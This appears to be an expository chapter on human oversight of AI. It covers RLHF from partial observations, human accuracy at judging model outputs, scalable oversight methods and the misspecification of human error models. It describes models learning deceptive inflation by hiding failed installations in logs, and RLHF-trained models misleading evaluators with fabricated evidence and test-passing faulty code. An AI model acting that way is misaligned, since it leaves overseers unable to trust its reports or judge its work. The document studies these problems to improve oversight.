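A person's answers can also shape a machine's later behaviour through training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people answer queries by comparing pairs of outputs, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and training pushes the machine towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard model of human error, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the evaluator saw everything the machine did.

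In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an evaluator who sees only an observation, such as a log file, and not the events behind it. She assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log, and she compares two logs by the value she expects behind each. Standard RLHF treats her comparisons as if she had seen the events themselves. If a given course of events always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF selects the policy that looks best to her on average.

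Write J for the true average value of a policy and J_obs for the average value that the evaluator would assign from what she sees. The two differ by her errors:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates what happened and E⁻ the average amount by which she underrates it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with the truly best policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it raises both E⁺ and J_obs, so that it looks better while she overrates it more. It shows *overjustification* if it lowers both E⁻ and J, so that it gives up real value while correcting her low opinion. Neither definition requires any intention on the machine's part.

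They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The selected policy has a higher J_obs than the best policy and a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

### Two terminal logs

In their first example, a machine installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The machine can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts a further 1, the figure in Lang and colleagues' main experiments.

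When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the evaluator cannot tell whether the machine stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. If she assigns probability *h* to a hidden failure, she values the log at 1 − 6*h*. She values a visible failure at −4, so hiding a failure makes the log look better to her whenever *h* is below 5/6.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and *h* is 0.5. Installing CUDA with errors visible has the highest true value, 3.5. Installing it with errors suppressed is worth only 3 but looks worth 4.5 to the evaluator, so RLHF selects it, which is deceptive inflation. Under the selected policy, every such log conceals a failure, but the evaluator still thinks this is only 50% likely. If she knew the machine's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J and hiding errors would no longer have an advantage.

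More suspicion does not solve the problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten and *h* is 0.9. The machine should install the drivers and stop, for a value of 1. But the resulting log looks worth −4.4 to her, because she assumes that it conceals a failure. Attempting the installation with errors visible both is and looks worth −2.5, so RLHF selects that. This is overjustification, because the machine makes an attempt that will probably fail in order to show that it is not hiding a failure. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, stopping is best, but no level of suspicion leads RLHF to select it.

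In the second example, the machine has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 and failure subtracts 1. By default, the log records only failures. A verbose setting also records success, but it subtracts 1 because the evaluator would rather not read the long log it produces. If success and failure are equally likely, the default installation is best and adds 2 on average.

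If the evaluator takes silence to mean success with probability 0.9, a silent log looks worth 4.5 to her, so she rates doing nothing after installing Python highest. If she puts that probability at only 0.1, she rates the verbose setting highest, and its true value is 1.5. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

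They also tested whether a learner does better if it knows what the evaluator sees and believes. They simulated an evaluator's choice probabilities, fitted reward models with and without her belief built in, and computed the best policy under each.

| Task and chance of success | What she makes of silence | Truly best | Standard RLHF selects | RLHF with her belief built in selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
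| CUDA, 0.5 | 50% hidden failure | Install, errors visible | Install, errors hidden | Install, errors hidden |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install, errors visible | Stop |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 90% success | Install, default log | Stop | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 10% success | Install, default log | Install, verbose log | Install, default log |

Including the evaluator's belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases, though Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck. The results confirm that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but they don't show how often it operates in practice, because the worlds are tiny and the researchers wrote the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

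### What remains unknown when her beliefs are known

The CUDA example stays difficult because her answers lack some of the information the learner needs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the machine suppressed errors, so her comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits her answers exactly as well as 0 for a success without suppression and 20 for one with it. A learner that settles on the second pair will suppress errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs and unlimited data.

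Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty *ambiguity* and characterise it exactly. It is the set of all changes to the assumed values of outcomes that some reward function could produce and that leave all her expectations the same. The NumPy example has no such changes, so her answers determine what she values, up to a constant that affects no decision. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the learner's model of her beliefs also cause only small errors in the values it infers. If ambiguity remains, some of the values that fit her answers can lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

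In practice, nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that the evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or simple. Her belief is a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present, and her rating is the sum of those strengths, weighted by how much she cares about each feature. They recall an early simulation in which evaluators rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs would attribute their approval to grasping.

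For this repair to work, the learner must know which features she uses, how they relate to what really happens, and which features she perceives in each example. The examples must also be varied enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if her ratings, together with the model, leave no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the learner can reproduce the true features of everything that could happen by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists she perceives.

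Prior knowledge of a person's values can sometimes make up for what she cannot see. In one example, an evaluator sees a hand and a button in a small grid only from below, so some positions look identical to her. A system learning her values can still recover them if it already knows that she rewards only pressing and does not care about the orientation of the scene. Without the assumption about orientation, her values remain ambiguous.

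Because exact knowledge of an evaluator's beliefs is unrealistic, Lang and Forré require only a model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the covering model is also complete, the learner infers the right values without identifying the evaluator's actual features. Covering can make completeness harder to achieve, since a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, but offer this as a preliminary proposal without experiments.

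### What more disclosure can cure

If the person only lacks a fact, telling her that fact helps. In the File Deletion Game, a machine that always waits earns 1 if she does not know the type of code and 2 if she does. In the CUDA example, a log that always recorded failures would make it impossible to hide them. Such remedies take little effort when the missing fact is small and she knows what to do with it.

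Disclosure can burden the evaluator more than it helps her. The verbose NumPy log accurately records what happened, but she would rather have the default installation and a short log. Lang and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI systems take on more complex tasks, because evaluating everything a system did will take longer. The machine could send a summary instead, but she would then depend on the machine to choose what to include.

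Disclosure helps least when the person has all the facts but cannot use them. Lang and Forré treat lack of access to information and lack of capacity to evaluate it as separate obstacles, and illustrate the second with an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The evaluator can read every line and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. The partially observable off-switch game rules out this obstacle by assuming a perfectly rational person, who draws every conclusion that her information supports. A machine could send her the whole proof and safely leave the verdict to her, but a real person might still have to guess after reading it.

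In another example from Lang and Forré, an evaluator rates several fully visible programs and does not notice a security vulnerability in one of them. If she values a valid program at 1 and a vulnerability at −10, she rates the vulnerable program at 1, although by her own values it deserves −9. If she never notices a vulnerability in any of the programs, her ratings are compatible with any value for vulnerabilities, so a learner could conclude that she likes them.

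Adding one program with a vulnerability that she does notice removes the ambiguity. She rates it at −9, and a learner that knows what she noticed in each program can infer that she values a vulnerability at −10. It can then lower its rating of the program she misjudged. This works if the machine consults her, because it can correct for what she missed. But if the machine lets her verdict decide whether the misjudged program runs, she approves it and the program runs with the vulnerability.

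## How well people judge complex work, and what assistance adds

The example of the evaluator who overlooks a vulnerability is hypothetical, so it does not show how often real people approve faulty work. Experimenters can measure this only on tasks where they know the right answer and the evaluators do not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks to compare people's judgments of a language model's output before and after the model was trained on signals of human approval.

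### Evaluators before and after training on approval

In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), a question and two possible answers. It picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom said they were teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. People with no time limit had established the right answers by agreeing on the reading questions and writing an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

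Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments on this task, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, the programmers had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones. This reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other.

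| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings from the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate in any of the three cases. The evaluators were right 57% to 69% of the time before the training and 42% to 54% of the time after it. Both ranges are below the 70% accuracy that the judge in the running example needed before a machine should obey her.

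The programmers tried at least as hard with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers had to rely on their tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one pair of wrong programs, the share of the benchmark's tests passed fell from 58.3% before training to 26.8% after, yet only the program from after training passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer.

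In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness itself. The model improved at the task and misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward signal caused the damage.

The evidence supports the direction of these effects better than their size. The models had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and only ten people judged the programs. The evaluators in the reading task also had only three minutes, which is too little time to read the passages, so they were in much the same position as the evaluator who sees a partial log in the theory of feedback on partial views. The programmers could see the whole program and run it, and they still approved more of the faulty programs.

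### Where people still judge better than the machine

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a narrower task. In it, 475 people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate, with about five people rating each sentence. They could search the web. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system with a search engine scored 87.7% on the same task.

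Jain and colleagues also measured the AI system's confidence in each verdict by running it 50 times and counting how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the people. They therefore used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the people's majority vote otherwise. Accuracy on the full set rose to 89.3%, significantly above the AI system alone.

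This follows the rule for binding deference with equal stakes. The gain depends on the machine detecting where it is weak. It may be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the 0.62 threshold for its results on the same sentences. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

People had no say on about 85% of the sentences. That may be acceptable in fact-checking, where the experimenters could compare both sides with an answer key. The key came from other people, whom Jain and colleagues describe as high-quality raters, so the experiment measures how closely ordinary raters match better ones. Nobody could calculate these percentages for questions on which even the best raters are unreliable.

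### 722 manuscripts

Research mathematics is an example of work that is hard even for experts. In February 2026, OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions*, and acknowledged that correctness in such work is "hard to establish without expert review". On 6 October, it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* the release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, far more than experts could review quickly. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and most results had taken about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service.

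OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

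Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If the company's account is right, the episode is weaker evidence about human review, because an internal audit may have relied on machines.

The three withdrawals among the 722 manuscripts reflect only the errors that someone had found and judged fatal after one day, when nobody had yet read most of the manuscripts carefully, so they don't give an error rate either. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

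Some of the manuscripts were so hard to read that readers could not begin checking them for errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away. Others were more positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

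### What a machine-checked proof replaces

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is equally strict however long or well written the proof is. Lean has a keyword that lets an author leave a gap, so a reader must also make sure that the proof does not use it or add assumptions of its own. After that, nobody needs to follow the argument to know that the formal theorem is true.

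The tests in the programming experiment are a similar but weaker check than a Lean proof. A proof covers every case the theorem mentions, while a program can pass 34 tests and still fail on a case they don't cover. For results that have no Lean proof, someone still has to check the manuscript by reading and understanding it, or produce a formal proof later.

Lean checks only the formal version of a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while p(0) = 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean code passed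 might conclude that the original argument was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but one that differs from the paper's.

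People also have to decide whether the formal theorem is the one they wanted. In late October OpenAI announced a result on the Yang–Mills problem, which asks in part whether a set of equations used throughout particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They also had a 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand". It was sensible for people to check that the formal version matched the question and leave the rest to a computer.

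But the part that they kept for themselves is still in dispute. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes unless further properties are also proved. In Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write that description, called the proof a "very important milestone". The two do not flatly contradict each other, because a milestone may still fall short of what the description requires. The Lean checker cannot settle their disagreement, because they differ over which theorem counts as a solution.

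A similar check on whether an outcome is good would need a formal definition of "good". For a machine that serves a person, that definition would be the true objective, written out in full, and if anyone could supply it, the machine would not need to ask. A checker could certify that a plan satisfies the designers' best attempt at a definition, but the dirt-dumping vacuum cleaner would also pass such a check.

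### Splitting the question, criticising the answer, staging a debate

The main reply to these difficulties is that people do not have to judge complex work unaided. Someone who cannot assess a whole plan may be able to assess a small piece of it, and an AI system might find the right piece to show her. Researchers call this scalable oversight, though Jain and colleagues call it *amplified oversight*. The three best-known methods are decomposition, critique and debate.

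Decomposition replaces a hard question with easier subquestions. To help a person judge whether a long report is accurate, an assistant might list its claims, find evidence for each, and ask her about one claim at a time, so she never has to keep the whole report in mind. A fixed rule then combines her answers, for example by calling the report accurate only if she judged every claim accurate.

Breaking a task into parts works only if the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all of which must be right for it to stand, and a judge has a 95% chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others. Her chance of judging all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To get all 20 right three times in four, she would need to be right about each step 98.6% of the time. Having several people check each step would help if they make different mistakes,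 but not if the assistant had left out the step that contains the error, because none of them would see it.

In critique, a second model lists flaws in the output, and a person decides whether each one is real. Confirming an error is often easier than finding it. The evaluator who overlooked the vulnerability might recognise it immediately if a critic pointed to the line and gave an input that exploits it. But evaluators must be able to tell real flaws from invented ones, and a critic that lists more flaws tends to invent more.

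The mathematics release provides an informal example of a critique that gives the judge little to check. When asked about the release for the article in Information Age, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the manuscript cannot tell whether that verdict is right unless the critic also identifies a particular step that she can check herself.

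The published evidence on critic models is also mixed. According to a summary by Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds faults in other models' output, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone. If accuracy is the only aim, such a result is a reason to leave the person out.

In a debate, two models defend incompatible answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. A debater rewarded for winning gains by exposing a false step in its opponent's case, so the dispute can narrow from the whole question to one claim, and then to one line of evidence that the judge can check. Proponents hope that a false answer always rests on some false step and that the opponent can lead the judge to it. The judge does not need to understand the rest of the argument, but must be able to settle the last dispute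 correctly.

Research so far supports debate only in limited conditions. According to the literature review by Jain and colleagues, debate helps when the debaters know more than the judge, for example because they have read a text that the judge has not. The debaters then mainly supply missing facts, so the result is little evidence of whether debate helps a judge who has the facts but cannot use them.

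### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues tested several kinds of help on the sentences where their AI system was unsure. The assistant used decomposition. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers assigned raters to ten separate groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a single-round debate, and the rest saw different parts of the assistant's output.

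Most forms of help, including the assistant's full reasoning broken down into claims, made no significant difference to accuracy. Only the group that saw search results and selected quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the unaided group. Its members were right 73.3% of the time.

The other forms of assistance did influence people. When the assistant's verdict was correct, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than the unaided group, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the assistant was right and did not measurably lower accuracy when it was wrong.

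The debate group neither gained when the assistant was right nor lost when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suggest that its members may have ignored what they saw. The group also did significantly worse than the group with quotations. This is weak evidence against debate as a method, because the two sides could not reply to each other, and those replies should expose the weak step in an argument.

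In a follow-up, 264 people used the quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the sentences where the AI was unsure. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% when the votes came from unaided people and 87.7% for the AI alone. So people and an AI can judge more accurately together than either does alone, even in a task where the AI is the better judge overall.

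The assistant's benefit did not last. In a later test, the same pool of raters had more practice, and unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence levels made them significantly worse. Combining human and AI verdicts still worked, scoring 90.3%, but most of the raters' improvement had come from experience.

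### A plan to merge three maternity units

These experiments concern questions with factual answers, but someone asked to approve a plan usually has to judge both whether it will do what it is supposed to do and whether that would be good. Suppose a machine proposes that a rural region close three small maternity units and open one large one. It predicts that the change will prevent two deaths a year and add 40 minutes to the journeys of 3,000 families. A resident has to approve or refuse the plan.

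| Method | "Will the plan have these effects?" | "Would these effects be good?" | What the resident must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Confirms that the arithmetic follows from the assumptions | Nothing, unless someone has already defined "good" | Recognise whether the assumptions and the statement are the right ones |
| Selected evidence | Provides death rates and travel times from other regions | Shows what life was like for families there | Tell relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence |
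| Decomposition | Separates staffing, travel and survival rates | Separates the considerations but does not weigh them | Judge each part and notice a missing one |
| Critique | Points to an outdated figure | Points to families she had not thought about | Tell a real flaw from an invented one |
| Debate | Narrows a dispute about the forecast to one source | Presents a case for each side | Settle the last point in dispute |

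All five can work in principle on the first question, though none makes a forecast certain. If the two sides of a debate disagree about the number of deaths, they can trace the difference to a hospital study and then to the way that study counted transfers. The resident may be able to check the counting method without knowing anything else about obstetrics. The region can later compare the forecast with what happened.

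Some of this help also applies to the second question, because disagreements about what is good are often really disagreements about facts. A resident who opposes the plan because she thinks ambulances will be unavailable at night may change her mind when she sees the rota. A critic might also point out that families without cars would bear most of the burden, which she would have wanted to consider. In both cases she already has values that apply, and she learns more about what they imply for the plan.

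Forty minutes for 3,000 families comes to 2,000 hours of extra travel a year, or 1,000 hours for each death prevented. Decomposition can produce this figure, but the resident still has to judge whether that much travel is acceptable to prevent a death. The assistant could split the question again, by asking about an hour of travel while in labour or about the risk to one family, but she would still have to weigh one thing against another each time. If she has no view about the weights, smaller questions do not give her one, and combining her answers would also require weights.

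Jain and colleagues defend the role of people here by arguing that human preferences are an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI systems. This seems largely right for a resident who has a settled view about lives and journeys. No machine can correct her about what she prefers, and if assistance gives her a sound forecast, she can judge the plan. The argument is weaker for someone who has never considered the matter, because being the authority on one's own preferences is of little use before one has them. They also note that human values continue to evolve, which is a reason to keep asking people but does not ensure that any particular answer is reliable.

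Researchers could not easily test whether the methods improve answers to the second question, because nobody has an answer key for the maternity plan. They could measure whether residents change their minds after a debate or agree with each other more. But either change might come from better understanding or from one debater's skill, and experiments on persuasion suggest that the debater's skill is a serious possibility. It might also reflect preferences that residents formed only while answering.

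Debate has an additional difficulty with such questions because it relies on finding a smaller claim that the judge can check. Two debaters who agree on the two deaths and the 2,000 hours have no factual claim left to dispute. They can still give reasons for and against the plan, and the resident may find one side's reasons more appealing, but neither debater can show her a false step in the other's case.

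## Inferring values when the model of human error is wrong

Even after a resident has heard both sides of the debate about the maternity units, the machine has to infer her values from her answer. If she refuses the merger, she may dislike its effects, she may have misjudged them, or she may refuse anything new. Her answer is "no" in each case, so the machine can learn what she values only by assuming something about how her answers depend on her values. That assumption is its human error model. The earlier comparison of obeying and consulting assumed that the machine knew how often the person was right, but a real machine's model of her errors will be partly wrong.

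### One refusal and several sets of values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents her values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and so contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A machine observing her has to infer both from the behaviour they produce together. To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation.

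Even then, every possible R fits the observed behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour from it. Suppose the resident refuses every merger the machine proposes.

| What she values | How she decides | What a machine serving her should do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the local units (R) | Always picks what she values most | Drop the plan |
| Merging the units (−R) | Always picks what she values least | Go ahead |
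| Neither | Says no from habit | Either |

All three accounts predict her refusals so far. They also predict every later one, so no further proposal could tell them apart.

This is worse than the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from behaviour. A machine may be unable to tell whether someone values everything twice as much as it estimated, but this is harmless because she would make the same choices. Other ambiguities shrink when the machine can observe a rational person in many different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that what a machine infers from sufficiently varied environments carries over to new ones, even if the data do not fully determine the person's values. Varied environments do not resolve the ambiguity in the second row of the table, because the person there picks what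 she values least in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half the largest that any policy could cause.

### What simplicity adds

The second row looks absurd, but the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do to dismiss contrived ones, does not solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

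An explanation of a person's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. A program for the explanation therefore needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour, so the behaviour cannot be much more complex than its simplest explanation. Starting from a program for the behaviour, a few extra instructions are enough to build an explanation such as "she does this whatever she values". A few others give "in every situation she values doing exactly what she does, and she always picks what she values most". Reversing both halves gives a third explanation, in which she values doing what she does least and always picks what she values least. All three are therefore close to the shortest explanation possible, although we learn nothing useful about her from any of them.

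The same reversal applies to the correct explanation. If she has values R and a realistic mixture of good sense and bias, someone with values −R and the reverse of that mixture behaves identically. The second description is about as long as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the correct explanation is much longer than the useless ones. A realistic account of a person has to include the strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so the account needs information that is not in her behaviour.

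Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in a sufficiently odd language the correct explanation would be the shortest. They restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as putting a minus sign in front of a reward function.

Another possible reply is that the conjecture is false. Her behaviour does come from her actual values and reasoning, so perhaps the shortest program for it works by describing them. But this would not rule out the reversed explanation, which would then be nearly as short. A small difference in length could still matter, because a prior based on program length typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. A difference of ten bits would give odds of about 1,000 to 1. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's result only limits the size of the difference,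 and the reversed explanation might be shorter in some programming languages.

A more practical reply is that people infer each other's preferences every day and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share what they call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these beliefs, but a designer can build them into a machine. The question is then how accurate they have to be.

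### A thousand answers and the wrong sign

Suppose that a person, on reflection, prefers A to B by 1 unit, but a bias makes 60% of her answers favour B. Perhaps B has the more familiar name. The machine uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1, so it assumes that she picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the value of A minus the value of B. An unbiased person with a gap of 1 would pick A 73% of the time. This person picks it 40% of the time, so the machine infers

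gap = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41.

It concludes that she prefers B. The standard error of this estimate after *n* answers is about 1/√(n × 0.4 × 0.6), so it shrinks as the machine asks more questions. The table is for answers that split exactly 60 to 40 and a machine with no initial leaning.

| Answers | Estimated gap | Standard error | Machine's probability that she prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 0.65 | 26% |
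| 100 | −0.41 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 1,000 | −0.41 | 0.065 | Less than one in a billion |

The standard error reflects only the random variation in her answers. The error caused by the bias is 1.41 units, and it is as large after a thousand answers as after ten. She loses 1 unit every time the machine chooses B on her behalf. A machine this confident would have little reason to follow a later correction.

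The machine could instead allow for a bias of unknown size that adds to the gap or subtracts from it. It would then face a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it could infer only the sum of the gap and the bias, −0.41, from her answers. A gap of −0.41 with no bias fits that sum, and so does a gap of 1 with a bias of −1.41 or a gap of −2 with a bias of 1.59.

Suppose the machine models the possible bias as a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Its best estimate of the gap is still −0.41, which has the wrong sign, but its uncertainty never falls below 1 unit. However many answers it collects, it therefore keeps a probability of at least 34% that she prefers A.

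### Which mistakes the Boltzmann model tolerates

Some errors in the model do no harm. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which ones for a learner with unlimited data, using two standards of success. The weaker standard requires only that the inferred values have the same best policies as the true ones, and the stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

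The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard exactly when, in every situation, the person takes her best action more often than any other. (Formally she must also take every action some of the time, but Skalse and Abate expect most algorithms to work without this.) Her error rate need not follow the Boltzmann formula. The person who favours B in 60% of her answers does not meet the condition, because her most frequent answer is wrong.

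The stricter standard allows only one kind of error, a wrong value of β. Here β measures the noise in her answers, so the inferred gap in the example is β × ln(0.4/0.6). Doubling β would change the gap from −0.41 to −0.81. Every other gap would double too, so the ranking would stay the same.

Other errors disturb the ranking. Suppose someone gives her preferred answer 51% of the time, however much the choice matters to her. She prefers a safe ward to a dangerous one, and tea to coffee. The machine infers the direction of both preferences correctly, but it infers a gap in value of 0.04 for each. It will therefore rate a safe ward with coffee and a dangerous ward with tea as equally good.

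Skalse and Abate find that a learner that assumes people never err tolerates no deviation from that assumption. They also find that the standard models require the learner to know exactly what a person's actions lead to and exactly what her discount factor is, meaning the weight she gives to the next step's reward relative to this one's. In 2022 they expected small errors in these two assumptions to make the learner's conclusions only slightly wrong, but left the question for later work.

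Skalse and Abate's later results are less reassuring. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite order. If the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

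This can happen because a reward function may contain large rewards and penalties that cancel out over time at one discount factor. These do not influence behaviour, so behaviour provides no evidence against them. If they are around 1,000 and the machine's discount factor is wrong by 0.01, about 10 is left over at each step, which outweighs real differences of 1. Ruling out such reward functions in advance may avoid the problem, provided the person's true values are not among them.

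Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can reverse the values that a Boltzmann learner infers. Someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. A bias of half a percentage point towards B would therefore make the first person look like the second. This can be the largest possible error on their measure, though the person would lose only 0.01 from a single wrong choice. The loss matters more if the machine makes the same choice for millions of people.

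### Contrived biases and natural ones

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, but they begin with a negative result about tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model and any set of data, they construct a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error in the machine's estimate of her values is more than half the largest possible.

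They illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 means she likes low numbers, and a θ near 1 means she likes high ones. Suppose she picks 0.9. A machine that treats her as Boltzmann-rational infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that, if her θ is below 0.001, she is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. Her choice is then strong evidence that θ is almost 0. The interval is so narrow that the machine's model is nearly perfect everywhere else.

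Hong and his co-authors consider such people unlikely, because the bias has to sit exactly on the actions that the machine happens to observe. They then prove that, under an assumption about how behaviour changes with values,

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × D.

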